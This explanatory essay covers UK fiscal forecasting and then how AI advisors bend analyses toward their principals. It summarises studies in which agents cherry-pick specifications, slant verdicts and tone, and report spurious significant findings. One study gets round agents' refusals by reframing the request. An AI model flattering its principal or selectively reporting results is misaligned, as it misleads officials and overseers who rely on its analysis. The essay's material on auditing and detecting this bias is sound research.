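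A new model might not have changed the OBR's forecasts either. Its three-person committee makes the final judgment on trend productivity and could have overruled a gloomier model. NIESR instead wants a better understanding of what drives productivity, including the effects of public spending. Castle and colleagues' more modest suggestion avoids much of this dispute. They want the OBR to compare its forecasts with those of a simple method that adapts quickly, and to look for places where the model's pull toward the old trend is making the forecasts worse. If the official forecast were higher than the simple one for several years in a row, the OBR would have to explain why it expected a recovery this time.

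The OBR has learned from some of its errors. In 2022 it assumed that the effects of higher energy prices on wages and other prices would add 25 percent to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. In 2023 it concluded that the figure was closer to 50 percent, and it has since revised its equations for wages and some prices. The error about productivity was harder to learn from, because any single disappointing year could have meant only that the recovery was delayed.

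### Whether fiscal rules depend too much on the forecast

Even an unbiased forecast can be too uncertain to show whether a government will meet its fiscal rule. By the end of the OBR's latest forecast, the government's revenue and spending each exceed £1.5 trillion a year. Borrowing is the difference between the two, so an error of 1 percent in either changes it by £15 billion, as much as the government's margin under its main rule. The OBR also estimates that if productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than forecast, borrowing could be up to £40 billion higher.

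The writer Dan Davies thinks this makes the whole system unworkable. He argues in *headroom on the headroom* (Davies, 2026) that every six months the forecast gives the chancellor either a "war chest" to spend or a "black hole" to fill, mostly because of random changes in the forecast. Running costs and staff numbers are hard to cut quickly, so most of the cuts fall on investment, and stopping and starting investment projects is wasteful.

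The Treasury Committee heard similar criticism in an inquiry it launched after the early release of the OBR's November 2025 report led the OBR's chair to resign. The committee's report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), rejects fundamental changes to the OBR's position or independence, and argues that calls for reform often come from people who want more room to spend. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, blames chancellors for leaving themselves "razor-thin margins", which make small forecast changes matter so much. The committee does recommend an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules.

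Davies replied the same day that a larger margin wouldn't help, because it would become the new limit. If everyone expects a chancellor to keep £30 billion in reserve, a fall to £25 billion becomes a crisis. This is a real danger, but it depends on how the government presents the margin. A chancellor who announces in advance that the margin exists to absorb forecast errors, and then lets it do so, has a better chance of avoiding the cycle than one who starts with almost no margin.

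Davies is less convincing when he argues that forecast errors have to be random because a good model would already have used anything predictable. The OBR's productivity errors were not random, and they also did harm. According to NIESR, chancellors responded to missed debt targets by tightening their budgets, mainly by cutting public investment that could have raised productivity. Part of the stop-go pattern Davies describes may therefore come from optimism that a better forecast would have removed.

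In a second essay, *A question of capacity*, Davies (2026) complains that a five-year forecast misses most of the benefits of investment and most of the costs of neglect. The OBR's figures support this. It expected Labour's 2024 budget to have a broadly neutral effect on GDP by 2029–30, but estimated that the extra public investment, if sustained, could eventually raise the economy's capacity by 1.1 percent. A ten-year forecast would show more of that benefit, although under the committee's proposal it wouldn't help a chancellor meet the rules.

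Davies also suggests that partial information may be worse than none. However, *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce governments' borrowing costs, which suggests that investors value them somewhat despite their errors. Davies further suggests that a dishonest finance minister is a hypothetical problem compared with too little public investment, but the forecasts that euro countries made under the 3 percent deficit limit are a strong argument against this. Davies also proposes that the OBR add a sentence saying so when a surplus is well within the usual forecast error and should not be used to justify a change of policy. This would be easy and would work just as well for a shortfall.

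Part of the problem is the rules themselves. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) points out that a government can meet the debt rule with promises it never keeps, because debt only has to be falling by the third year of the forecast, and each new forecast pushes that year back. A forecaster that must take those promises at face value can't close this loophole, even if it is independent.

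### Remedies for an honest forecaster

In October 2026 the OBR reported that nobody in government had pressed it to change its conclusions and that it had received all the information it requested. Both are worth checking for any advisor, but neither check would have revealed the productivity error, and the second misses any information the advisor didn't know to request.

The same applies to an AI advisor. Suppose a finance ministry tests one with blind and informed runs and gets identical forecasts. The minister's hopes evidently had no effect on those runs. But if the system has learned from decades of economic writing that productivity always recovers, both forecasts will be too high by the same amount. If the ministry has left £10 billion of spending pressures out of the data, both forecasts will omit those pressures. To find the first error, an evaluator has to compare the forecasts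 with outcomes and with a simple method based on recent data. To find the second, someone outside the ministry's budget team has to check the inputs, preferably by asking the spending departments.

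## How an AI advisor's analysis bends toward its principal

An advisor can give its principal a favorable answer without stating anything false. It can favor statistical models that tend to produce that answer, report the most favorable of several results, or describe an unclear result in favorable terms. Researchers have observed AI systems doing all of these in experiments on data analysis. The size of the effect varies a lot with the AI system and the task, and an explicit request for a favorable result has usually had a larger effect than a hint of what the principal believes.

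### The economics of yes-men

Economists described the underlying incentive long before chatbots could make forecasts. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm relies on subjective judgments of their work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who has a rough estimate of a number and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge the employee's estimate by how close it is to the boss's own. The employee then gains from finding out what the boss thinks, even though this tells the boss nothing new.

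Suppose a ministry economist concludes that growth will be 1.5 percent, but her bonus depends on how close her report is to the minister's private estimate. If she knows nothing about that estimate, 1.5 is also her best guess of it, so she reports 1.5. If she learns that the minister expects 2 percent, she reports 2. If she hears only a rumor of 2 percent, and such rumors are usually off by about as much as her estimates differ from the minister's, her best report is the midpoint, 1.75. Her report then seems to confirm the minister's estimate, but it is partly based on that estimate.

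Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without performance pay, because the pay that makes people work hard also makes them conform. This is an argument for paying forecasters a fixed salary and not letting ministers rate them.

Overcoming Bias objects that bosses in this model should hide their opinions until they have the estimate, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. One explanation is that having subordinates who agree with them makes bosses look better to their own bosses. Similarly, a minister who has to defend a budget in parliament may value an advisor's agreement more than a better estimate.

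The model fits forecasting imperfectly, because everyone eventually finds out what growth was. But the minister decides whether the forecaster is any good long before the outcome of a five-year forecast is known.

### Training on approval

Chatbot developers want good answers, but for many questions they have no answer key, so they ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes pick an answer because it matches what they already believe, the chatbot learns to give answers like that, and an opinion in the user's request then shifts its answer toward that opinion.

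*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found early evidence that AI assistants bend their answers toward their users. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), a later test of sycophancy, assistants from several developers slanted their feedback to suit users, changed their answers when challenged, and repeated users' errors. In about 15,000 comparisons, matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of winning by about 6 percent. Training can reward this small advantage many thousands of times.

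In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model too flattering. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a BBC report that called the update "dangerously" sycophantic. Their own tests found sycophancy well beyond that update. Across 11 models from several developers, the AI systems endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with users in 51 percent of the conflicts where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

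Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people, who rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than the critical ones. People who got flattering answers were also more willing to use the model again, by 13 percent in two of the three experiments. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and knowing that the advice came from an AI system didn't reduce its influence. So the market may reward sycophancy even if developers change their training. A ministry that chooses an AI system by asking ministers which one they find most helpful could easily end up with the most agreeable one. These experiments were about personal conflicts, though, and officials can check a budget forecast with colleagues and against data.

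Human approval may be a weaker cause than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. The share of choices in which the winning answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Most often the two answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

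Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy, one of which is the use of AI systems to grade answers during training. The researchers picked values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grader favor agreement. A small model trained with graders that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose graders played them down.

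The other source was information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, the largest effect measured after training. A long analytical text without a profile lowered it slightly. A ministry directly controls this information because it writes the *standing instructions*, the text an operator gives an AI system before any user speaks to it. Instructions that describe the minister's priorities are a user profile, even if their author only meant to make the answers more relevant.

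### How true facts can mislead a principal

Sycophancy can mislead a principal even if every fact in the answer is true. Suppose seven out of ten economic indicators look good when trend growth is strong, and three out of ten when it is weak. A minister who thinks strong and weak growth equally likely asks a chatbot whether growth is strong. Growth is actually weak, so ten indicators picked at random would typically include three good ones and leave the minister only 3 percent sure that growth is strong. If the chatbot instead picks seven good indicators and three bad ones to fit the minister's question, the minister will be 97 percent sure. All ten indicators are genuine, and the minister's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picked them at random.

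Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. People given examples chosen to fit their current hypothesis become more confident in it but, on average, get no closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5 percent found the rule. With GPT-5.1 in its default state, only 5.9 percent did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. When the chatbot was instructed to contradict people's guesses, 14.1 percent found the rule, still fewer than with random examples. A minister may therefore need a representative selection of evidence more than an advisor told to disagree.

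### From a belief to a reported number

A forecast or a statistical estimate depends on a *specification*, a complete set of choices about data, variables and statistical model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded every specification that AI agents (here meaning AI systems that write and run their own code) tried while producing a result.

The agents worked on four questions that divide researchers: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria affect body weight. For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two short paragraphs with opposing beliefs and put one of them in each agent's standing instructions. They also told every agent to analyze the data rigorously, and told none to reach a particular result. The agents ran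 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. There were 20 runs for each belief on each question, which gave 160 findings in all.

The immigration question allows a comparison with people, because 42 human research teams with known views on immigration had analyzed the same survey data. The table shows the gap between the two camps' average estimates. A gap of 0.028 means they differed by 2.8 percentage points on how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point.

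| Analysts | Gap between the two camps |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.028 |
| AI agents | 0.020 |
| AI agents, scrambled data | 0.008 |

The agents reproduced 72 percent of the human gap. For the last row, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so any link with welfare support could only be chance. The agents' results still leaned toward their assigned beliefs, with a gap about 40 percent as large as with the real data. Opposing beliefs also led to different results on the other three questions.

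The bias built up gradually. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. One important choice was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative effects on welfare support, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for agents with pro-immigration beliefs.

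Agents also reacted differently to the same result. When a simple model showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and decided to adjust for them. This adjustment is standard practice, and on average it made negative conclusions more likely. The bias was in how agents chose which results to recheck, since an analyst who keeps rechecking only unwelcome results will tend to stop at a welcome one.

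The agents' final choice of which finding to report added to the bias. On all four questions, the reported finding fitted their assigned belief better than the average specification from the last round did.

To see how much this last step could matter for a growth forecast, suppose 100 defensible specifications give forecasts that form a bell curve around 1.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest forecast will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, at 2 percent. A ministry that needs 2 percent to stay under its deficit limit could therefore find a defensible model that forecasts it, without anyone changing any figures. In the experiment, a full run of 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

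Reviewers approved most of the findings. An AI reviewer, using a different model, passed 137 of the 160, or 86 percent, and was about equally likely to pass either side's. The gaps above include only the findings it passed. Experts with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the analyses, and a majority approved 31, though they often disagreed with one another. The AI and the experts saw a summary of the chosen specification but not the other 99. Miao and colleagues therefore propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible ones. A fiscal council has the same difficulty when it sees only the ministry's finished forecast.

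### From a number to a verdict

The principal may never look at the estimates, only at the *verdict*, the analyst's conclusion in words. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) studied estimates and verdicts separately, using the same immigration question and two agents. These were Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent analyzed the data 20 times with a neutral request. It analyzed the data another 20 times in the role of a social scientist who favored tougher immigration laws and was convinced that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In a final 20 runs, it was asked to try several defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

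The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with the verdict that the data supported the hypothesis:

| Agent | Neutral request | Stated belief | Request for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used, but their average estimates barely changed, and the small increases in favorable verdicts could easily be due to chance. The request for support raised Claude Code's rate of favorable verdicts from 10 to 90 percent, but its estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, which could also be due to chance.

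Claude Code reached opposite verdicts from similar estimates mostly by leaving out a rule for judging the estimates. With the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six effects had to be negative and significant. With the request for support, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a favorable verdict. Claude Code loosened a standard in only three runs, so a reviewer looking for loosened standards would have missed most of the problem.

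Codex seems to have resisted the request, though perhaps not completely. The share of its estimates that were positive and significant, contrary to the hypothesis, fell from 15.8 to 5.0 percent. An analyst steered by the request would produce fewer such results, although this change too could be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues instead read the drop as a sign that the request hadn't steered Codex's choices.

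Claude Code was arguably following instructions, since the request told it to select favorable results. That makes no difference to a member of parliament who sees the verdict but not the request. The equivalent in a budget report would be the heading "compliance remains achievable" above deficit forecasts of 2.7 to 3.5 percent of GDP, most of which exceed the legal limit of 3 percent. An evaluator who compared only the numbers might find no difference between a blind run, in which nothing reveals the principal's hopes, and an informed run.

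### Why the studies disagree

A stated belief changed the results in Miao and colleagues' experiment but not in Alizadeh and colleagues', even though both used the immigration data. One likely reason is how much the agents searched. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications, and their agents showed no gap in the first round of ten. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide when to stop, and Claude Code reported an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates from each run, which excludes any bias from choosing a preferred estimate at the end.

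Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral request. If each belief moves the estimate by the same amount, the first comparison will show twice the difference. The wording may also have affected the results, because one study paraphrased positions from the scientific literature and the other added a political opinion, which might influence a model less. Finally, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are more capable than Sonnet 4.6.

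*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) suggests that the bias depends on more than the model. It reports 4,946 analyses by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether television news is related to how well people's political labels match their opinions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to the verdicts, even though these models were older than Sonnet 4.6. The agents didn't have to work through 100 specifications, so forced searching may be what turns a belief into a large bias.

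Again, asking for support had a much larger effect. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the question, under instructions that openly encouraged a search for favorable results than under the most skeptical instructions.

An AI auditor caught some of this. It rejected more than half of the analyses whose instructions encouraged a search for support, and between a fifth and a quarter of the rest. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the difference in verdicts but didn't eliminate it. Unlike the reviewers who approved most of the findings in the experiment with opposing beliefs, this auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. That probably helped, although agents following instructions to search for support also leave more for an auditor to find.

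### Newer agents

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested the role of the model more directly by repeating the immigration experiment with opposing beliefs, using the same instructions and a corrected version of the data. The bias reappeared with Sonnet 4.6. Of the 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs, 13 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 with pro-immigration beliefs reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

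Miao and colleagues compared the two camps' z-statistics, which measure how strongly the data seem to support an effect. They reported a gap of 5.7 between the AI agents, nearly ten times the gap of 0.6 between the human teams. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, a figure in the same paper indicates that the AI gap was 4.2. Either number is much larger than the human gap.

The newer agents were still selective, however. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A significant result should turn up in about 5 percent of such trials if the analyst chooses the test in advance. The agents reported one far more often:

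| Agent | Trials with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at two dates. If these 18 measures were independent, an analyst who tested each once and reported the best would find a significant result by chance in 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60 percent of trials. GPT-6-Luna's 98 percent suggests a wider search, for example across subgroups or sets of control variables. The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a closely related test and ran them on fresh data with no effects, 4 to 6 percent of the results were significant, about the 5 percent expected by chance.

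This selectiveness doesn't necessarily favor the principal. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding to lead a policy brief. The agent compared six outcomes and chose one that showed immigration reducing support for the welfare state, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". The result was strong but awkward for the client. The agent led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 repeats, and in 11 of 20 runs for an anti-immigration client.

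To check whether the strength of the result had influenced this choice, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where the result looked at least as strong as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. An agent can therefore ignore its principal's politics and still exaggerate. A finance ministry's agent could produce a striking forecast in either direction, so an evaluator should test separately for a preference for strong results and a preference for welcome ones.

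The same model can also behave differently from one task to the next. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding about a minimum wage increase, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to pick the strongest of about 30 results, saying this would overstate the evidence. Its choice of analysis didn't depend on how significant the result was. It sometimes recognized the data from a famous study, but disguising the data made almost no difference. Yet in trials of a program with no effect, it reported significant findings 74 percent of the time.

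Results like these also go out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Queen and Zou, who found that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months. A ministry can't assume that its model behaves like the ones in a published study, or that its next model will behave like its current one.

### Whether forecasts bend too

All four studies of AI analysts used existing data and questions about the past or present. A growth forecast could be harder to skew, because an outlier would stand out next to private forecasts. But it also depends on judgments that no data can settle yet, such as whether productivity will recover, and these leave more room for optimism.

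Few studies seem to test directly whether AI forecasts follow a principal's stated hopes, and the closest ones each cover part of the problem. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model how likely an outcome is when the request contains no opinion, when an unnamed person predicts the outcome, and when the user predicts it. It includes the unnamed person because a prediction can be legitimate evidence. Suppose a model puts the chance of 2 percent growth at 30 percent with no opinion, 35 percent when an unnamed person predicts it, and 50 percent when the user does. The first 5 points of the increase might be reasonable, but the other 15 look like sycophancy.

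Those numbers are invented, but real models seem to err in this direction. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Atwell and colleagues, which found that models move their probabilities further toward a user's beliefs than the evidence justifies.

Telling an AI advisor what its principal hopes for would be a cleaner test of this bias than telling it what the principal believes. A finance minister who predicts 2 percent growth may know something about upcoming policy, but a minister's need for 2 percent growth is almost no evidence about the economy, so nearly any shift in the advisor's forecast toward 2 percent would be a mistake.

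The bias could also enter before the forecast. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), a language model produced scores, such as sentiment scores, which a conventional statistical model then used to predict company earnings or stock returns. Some requests mentioned that the scores would be used in a forecast, and others didn't. The paper reports that mentioning this was enough to distort the scores. A ministry that uses AI to score business surveys could have the same problem, even if a conventional model calculates the growth forecast. But the requests disclosed a purpose and not a desired answer, so the distortion needn't be optimistic.

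An AI advisor can change the tone of its analysis without changing the numbers. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test that pressures AI systems as they write up statistical results and records changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone. The test includes pressure to be too negative as well as too positive, which matters because the two may not be equally effective. The paper cites Bardol (2025), in which users' negative emotions didn't reliably produce negative answers, and models tended to return to a neutral or positive tone. If the same is true of budget advice, a minister who wants good news will sway an AI advisor more easily than an official who wants to warn of trouble will.

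None of these tests measures how far a growth or deficit forecast moves when the AI system is told what the minister needs, which is the most important thing for a ministry to know. Researchers could measure this by comparing the forecasts and verdicts from several hundred runs, some with that information and some without it.

The studies of data analysis suggest that a current model's forecast would change little if an official only mentioned that the budget depends on 2 percent growth. They give more reason to worry about an official asking for the strongest defensible case for 2 percent, perhaps without thinking of it as pressure.

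## Testing an AI advisor for bias toward its principal

An auditor can measure how much an AI advisor's forecasts follow its principal's wishes by comparing blind and informed runs. Both use the same task and data, but only the informed run states the principal's hope or makes it easy to infer. A consistent difference between the answers must therefore come from the added text.

### Running the test

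The auditor starts by collecting tasks like those the advisor does for the ministry. Some can be past tasks, such as forecasting growth in 2024 with the data available in autumn 2023. Others should be live tasks, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The auditor then writes several versions of each task:

| Version | Added to the request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | |
| Hope for a high number | The budget works only if growth reaches 2 percent | No change |
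| Hope for a low number | The ministry wants a low forecast to justify a larger reserve | No change |
| New evidence | The statistics office has raised its growth estimate for last quarter | Usually a higher forecast |

One prompt should say the ministry hopes for a high number and the other that it hopes for a low one, because any extra text can change an answer. If the forecast rises in both cases, something else in the wording is probably responsible.

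A test should also word each of the principal's hopes in several ways. *Reporting Under Pressure* describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI agents refused a direct request for statistically significant results because they considered it scientific misconduct. When the researchers instead framed the request as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many statistical models and produced inflated estimates. A test with only the direct request would have missed this behavior. Real emails from ministry officials are a good source of wording.

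AI systems often give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should run each version several times, with no memory carried between runs, and average the forecasts. Suppose repeated forecasts for one task have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With one run of each version, chance alone typically separates the two forecasts by 0.4 × √2 = 0.57 points. With ten runs of each, it typically separates the two averages by 0.4 × √(2/10) = 0.18 points.

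### An invented example

Imagine an auditor who gives an advisor 40 growth-forecasting tasks, with ten runs of each version. For each task, the auditor subtracts the average blind forecast from the average forecast made when the ministry hopes for a high number. The 40 differences have a mean of +0.3 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.6:

standard error = 0.6 ÷ √40 = 0.095

t = 0.3 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 3.2

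An advisor that ignored the ministry's hopes would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. The true effect is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When the ministry hopes for a low number, the forecasts fall by a similar amount, which confirms that the advisor shifts its forecasts toward what the ministry hopes for.

The auditor also compares the blind forecasts with outcomes and finds them 0.5 points too high on average. The informed forecasts are therefore 0.8 points too high, and 0.3 of that comes from the ministry's wish. Hiding the wish from the advisor would remove only the 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is some mixture of shared optimism and bad luck.

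The 0.5 is much less certain than the 0.3 because it depends on what happened to the economy. If the blind forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their mean has a standard error of 0.24, and the true figure could be between about 0 and 1. If many of the tasks cover the same recession, the uncertainty is greater.

### Comparing verdicts as well as numbers

An advisor can keep the same forecast and still change its verdict, as Claude Code did when asked to support a hypothesis about immigration. The auditor can catch this with a rule written before the test, for example that the advisor may call compliance with the deficit limit "likely" only if it puts the chance above 60 percent. The auditor applies the rule to the advisor's numbers and counts, separately for blind and informed runs, how often the written verdict disagrees with the rule.

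A report's tone needs to be scored separately from its conclusion. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, a model wrote 480 reports on fixed summaries of statistical results, under four instructions. One summary described a study that was large enough to find an effect and had found none. When the model was told to build the strongest positive case, all 30 reports on this summary kept the correct conclusion, but an AI judge found a slanted tone in 27 of them. A minister who reads only the opening paragraph of such a report could easily get the wrong impression.

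Pressure can also damage an analysis without moving it in the requested direction. When the model was asked for a positive case about a study too small to settle anything, it got the conclusion wrong in all 30 reports, mostly by stating too confidently that there was no effect. When told to be "brutally critical" of a genuine effect, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 reports. An auditor who looked only for unwarranted good news would have missed both problems. The experiment used one invented summary for each kind of result, so the error rates may not carry over to budget reports.

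Some differences between blind and informed reports are harmless. A minister without economic training may need a shorter answer with more explanation. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, warn that tests based on descriptions of the user can wrongly count this kind of personalization as sycophancy. The auditor should decide in advance what may vary, such as length and vocabulary, and what must stay the same, such as the forecast, its stated uncertainty and the verdict.

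### When the principal's opinion is evidence

A minister's prediction, unlike a hope, can be legitimate evidence, so it may justify a small change in the forecast. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the right amount. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of 2 percent growth at 30 percent. In the past, ministers predicted 2 percent in 80 percent of the years when growth reached it and in 60 percent of the years when it didn't. After the minister's prediction, the chance should be

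(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36 percent

The chance could reasonably rise from 30 percent to 36, but not to 50. If ministers predict 2 percent every year, their prediction contains no information, so the chance should stay at 30 percent.

Auditors rarely have such a record. *BASIL* uses the model's own probabilities instead. The auditor asks the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be if it didn't. The auditor then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence, asks the model for that probability directly, and measures the gap. This requires no answer key, so it also works for questions nobody can settle yet. But it tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, so it can miss a model whose answers are all too optimistic.

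To test the effect of opinions, *BASIL* compares how much a model's estimate shifts when a prediction comes from the user and when the same prediction comes from someone else. All six models tested shifted more when it came from the user. Starting from a 50 percent chance, the extra shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 52 percent and the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.2, to about 76 percent. These are small or older models, and the tasks involved conversations and social judgments, so the figures are weak evidence about current models' economic forecasts.

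In a test of a ministry's advisor, the comparison prediction should come from someone as well informed as the finance minister, such as a senior official in another ministry, because an advisor may be right to give the minister's prediction more weight than a stranger's.

An auditor also shouldn't judge informed runs by accuracy alone. In the *BASIL* experiments, some models responded too weakly to evidence, and the user's opinion tended to move their answers closer to the Bayesian figure by accident. A hopeful minister could likewise make a pessimistic advisor's forecasts more accurate. The advisor would still be following the minister, and if its pessimism disappeared, the minister's influence would make its forecasts too optimistic.

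### Pushing in opposite directions

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid estimating how much information an opinion contains. They add a short phrase to a question, such as "it is certainly the case", and then replace it with its opposite. No other fact changes. The score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when pushed toward yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when pushed toward no)

If an advisor predicts that the deficit will stay within the limit in 60 percent of runs when pushed toward yes, and in 30 percent when pushed toward no, S is log₁₀(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.30. A score of zero means that the direction of the push made no difference, and a negative score means that the advisor said yes less often when pushed toward yes than when pushed toward no. The full formula adds a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero.

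On moral disputes from an online forum, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.13 (a ratio of roughly 1.3) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 (a ratio of roughly 3.3) for Mistral Large 3. Phrases that expressed more certainty generally had larger effects, and commands to treat the user's view as certain had the largest.

Bhalla and Gligorić count every response to such a phrase as sycophancy. That rule is too strict when a finance minister states a prediction, but it works when the minister expresses a hope. The score also doesn't depend on an AI judge that might be sycophantic itself.

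The auditor should report the two shares along with the score, because a ratio alone can mislead. Suppose an advisor predicts compliance in 90 percent of runs when pushed toward it and 80 percent when pushed away. The score for these runs is log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 0.05 if calculated for "compliance", but log₁₀(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.30 if calculated for "breach".

These experiments also show why an auditor has to test the complete system, including its standing instructions. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made two Claude models disagree with users more than they otherwise would have. A longer procedure, which made the model consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, worked better and brought most scores close to zero.

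### Checking that the advisor still listens

An advisor that ignores everything it is told would pass a test that varies only the principal's hopes, so the table of versions also includes new evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models on factual questions, adding an answer suggested either by the user or by a source described as reliable. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake by the model.

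| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the reliable source's suggestions. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made models less responsive to both users and reliable sources. A good advisor would have a low figure in the first column and, when the source is right, a high one in the second.

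Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the user's mistakes. So a ministry probably can't remove its advisor's bias by telling the advisor that the minister won't read the forecast.

### How unusual the reported forecast is

Blind and informed runs reveal a bias across many tasks, but parliament may want to know about one forecast that is already on the table. For this, Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value. It measures how extreme a reported result is among all the results that defensible analyses of the same data could have produced. They estimate it with a procedure called the *Agentic Bootstrap*, which works as follows:

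1. An AI system writes descriptions of analysts with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief, so that the search covers methods that each would try.
2. Agents given these descriptions analyze the data many times and record every specification, including the ones they would normally discard.
3. A separate AI reviewer removes specifications with serious errors.
4. The auditor finds where the reported result falls among those that remain.

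The last step uses the formula

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

The doubling accounts for extreme results in both directions. If someone picked an analysis at random, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so only 5 percent of analyses should have an m-value below 0.05.

Suppose again that defensible growth forecasts form a bell curve around 1.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. About 0.6 percent of them are 2 percent or higher. If the ministry reports 2 percent, m is 2 × 0.006 = 0.012. The ministry's model may be sound, but a member of parliament could reasonably ask why the ministry chose it over nearly all the others.

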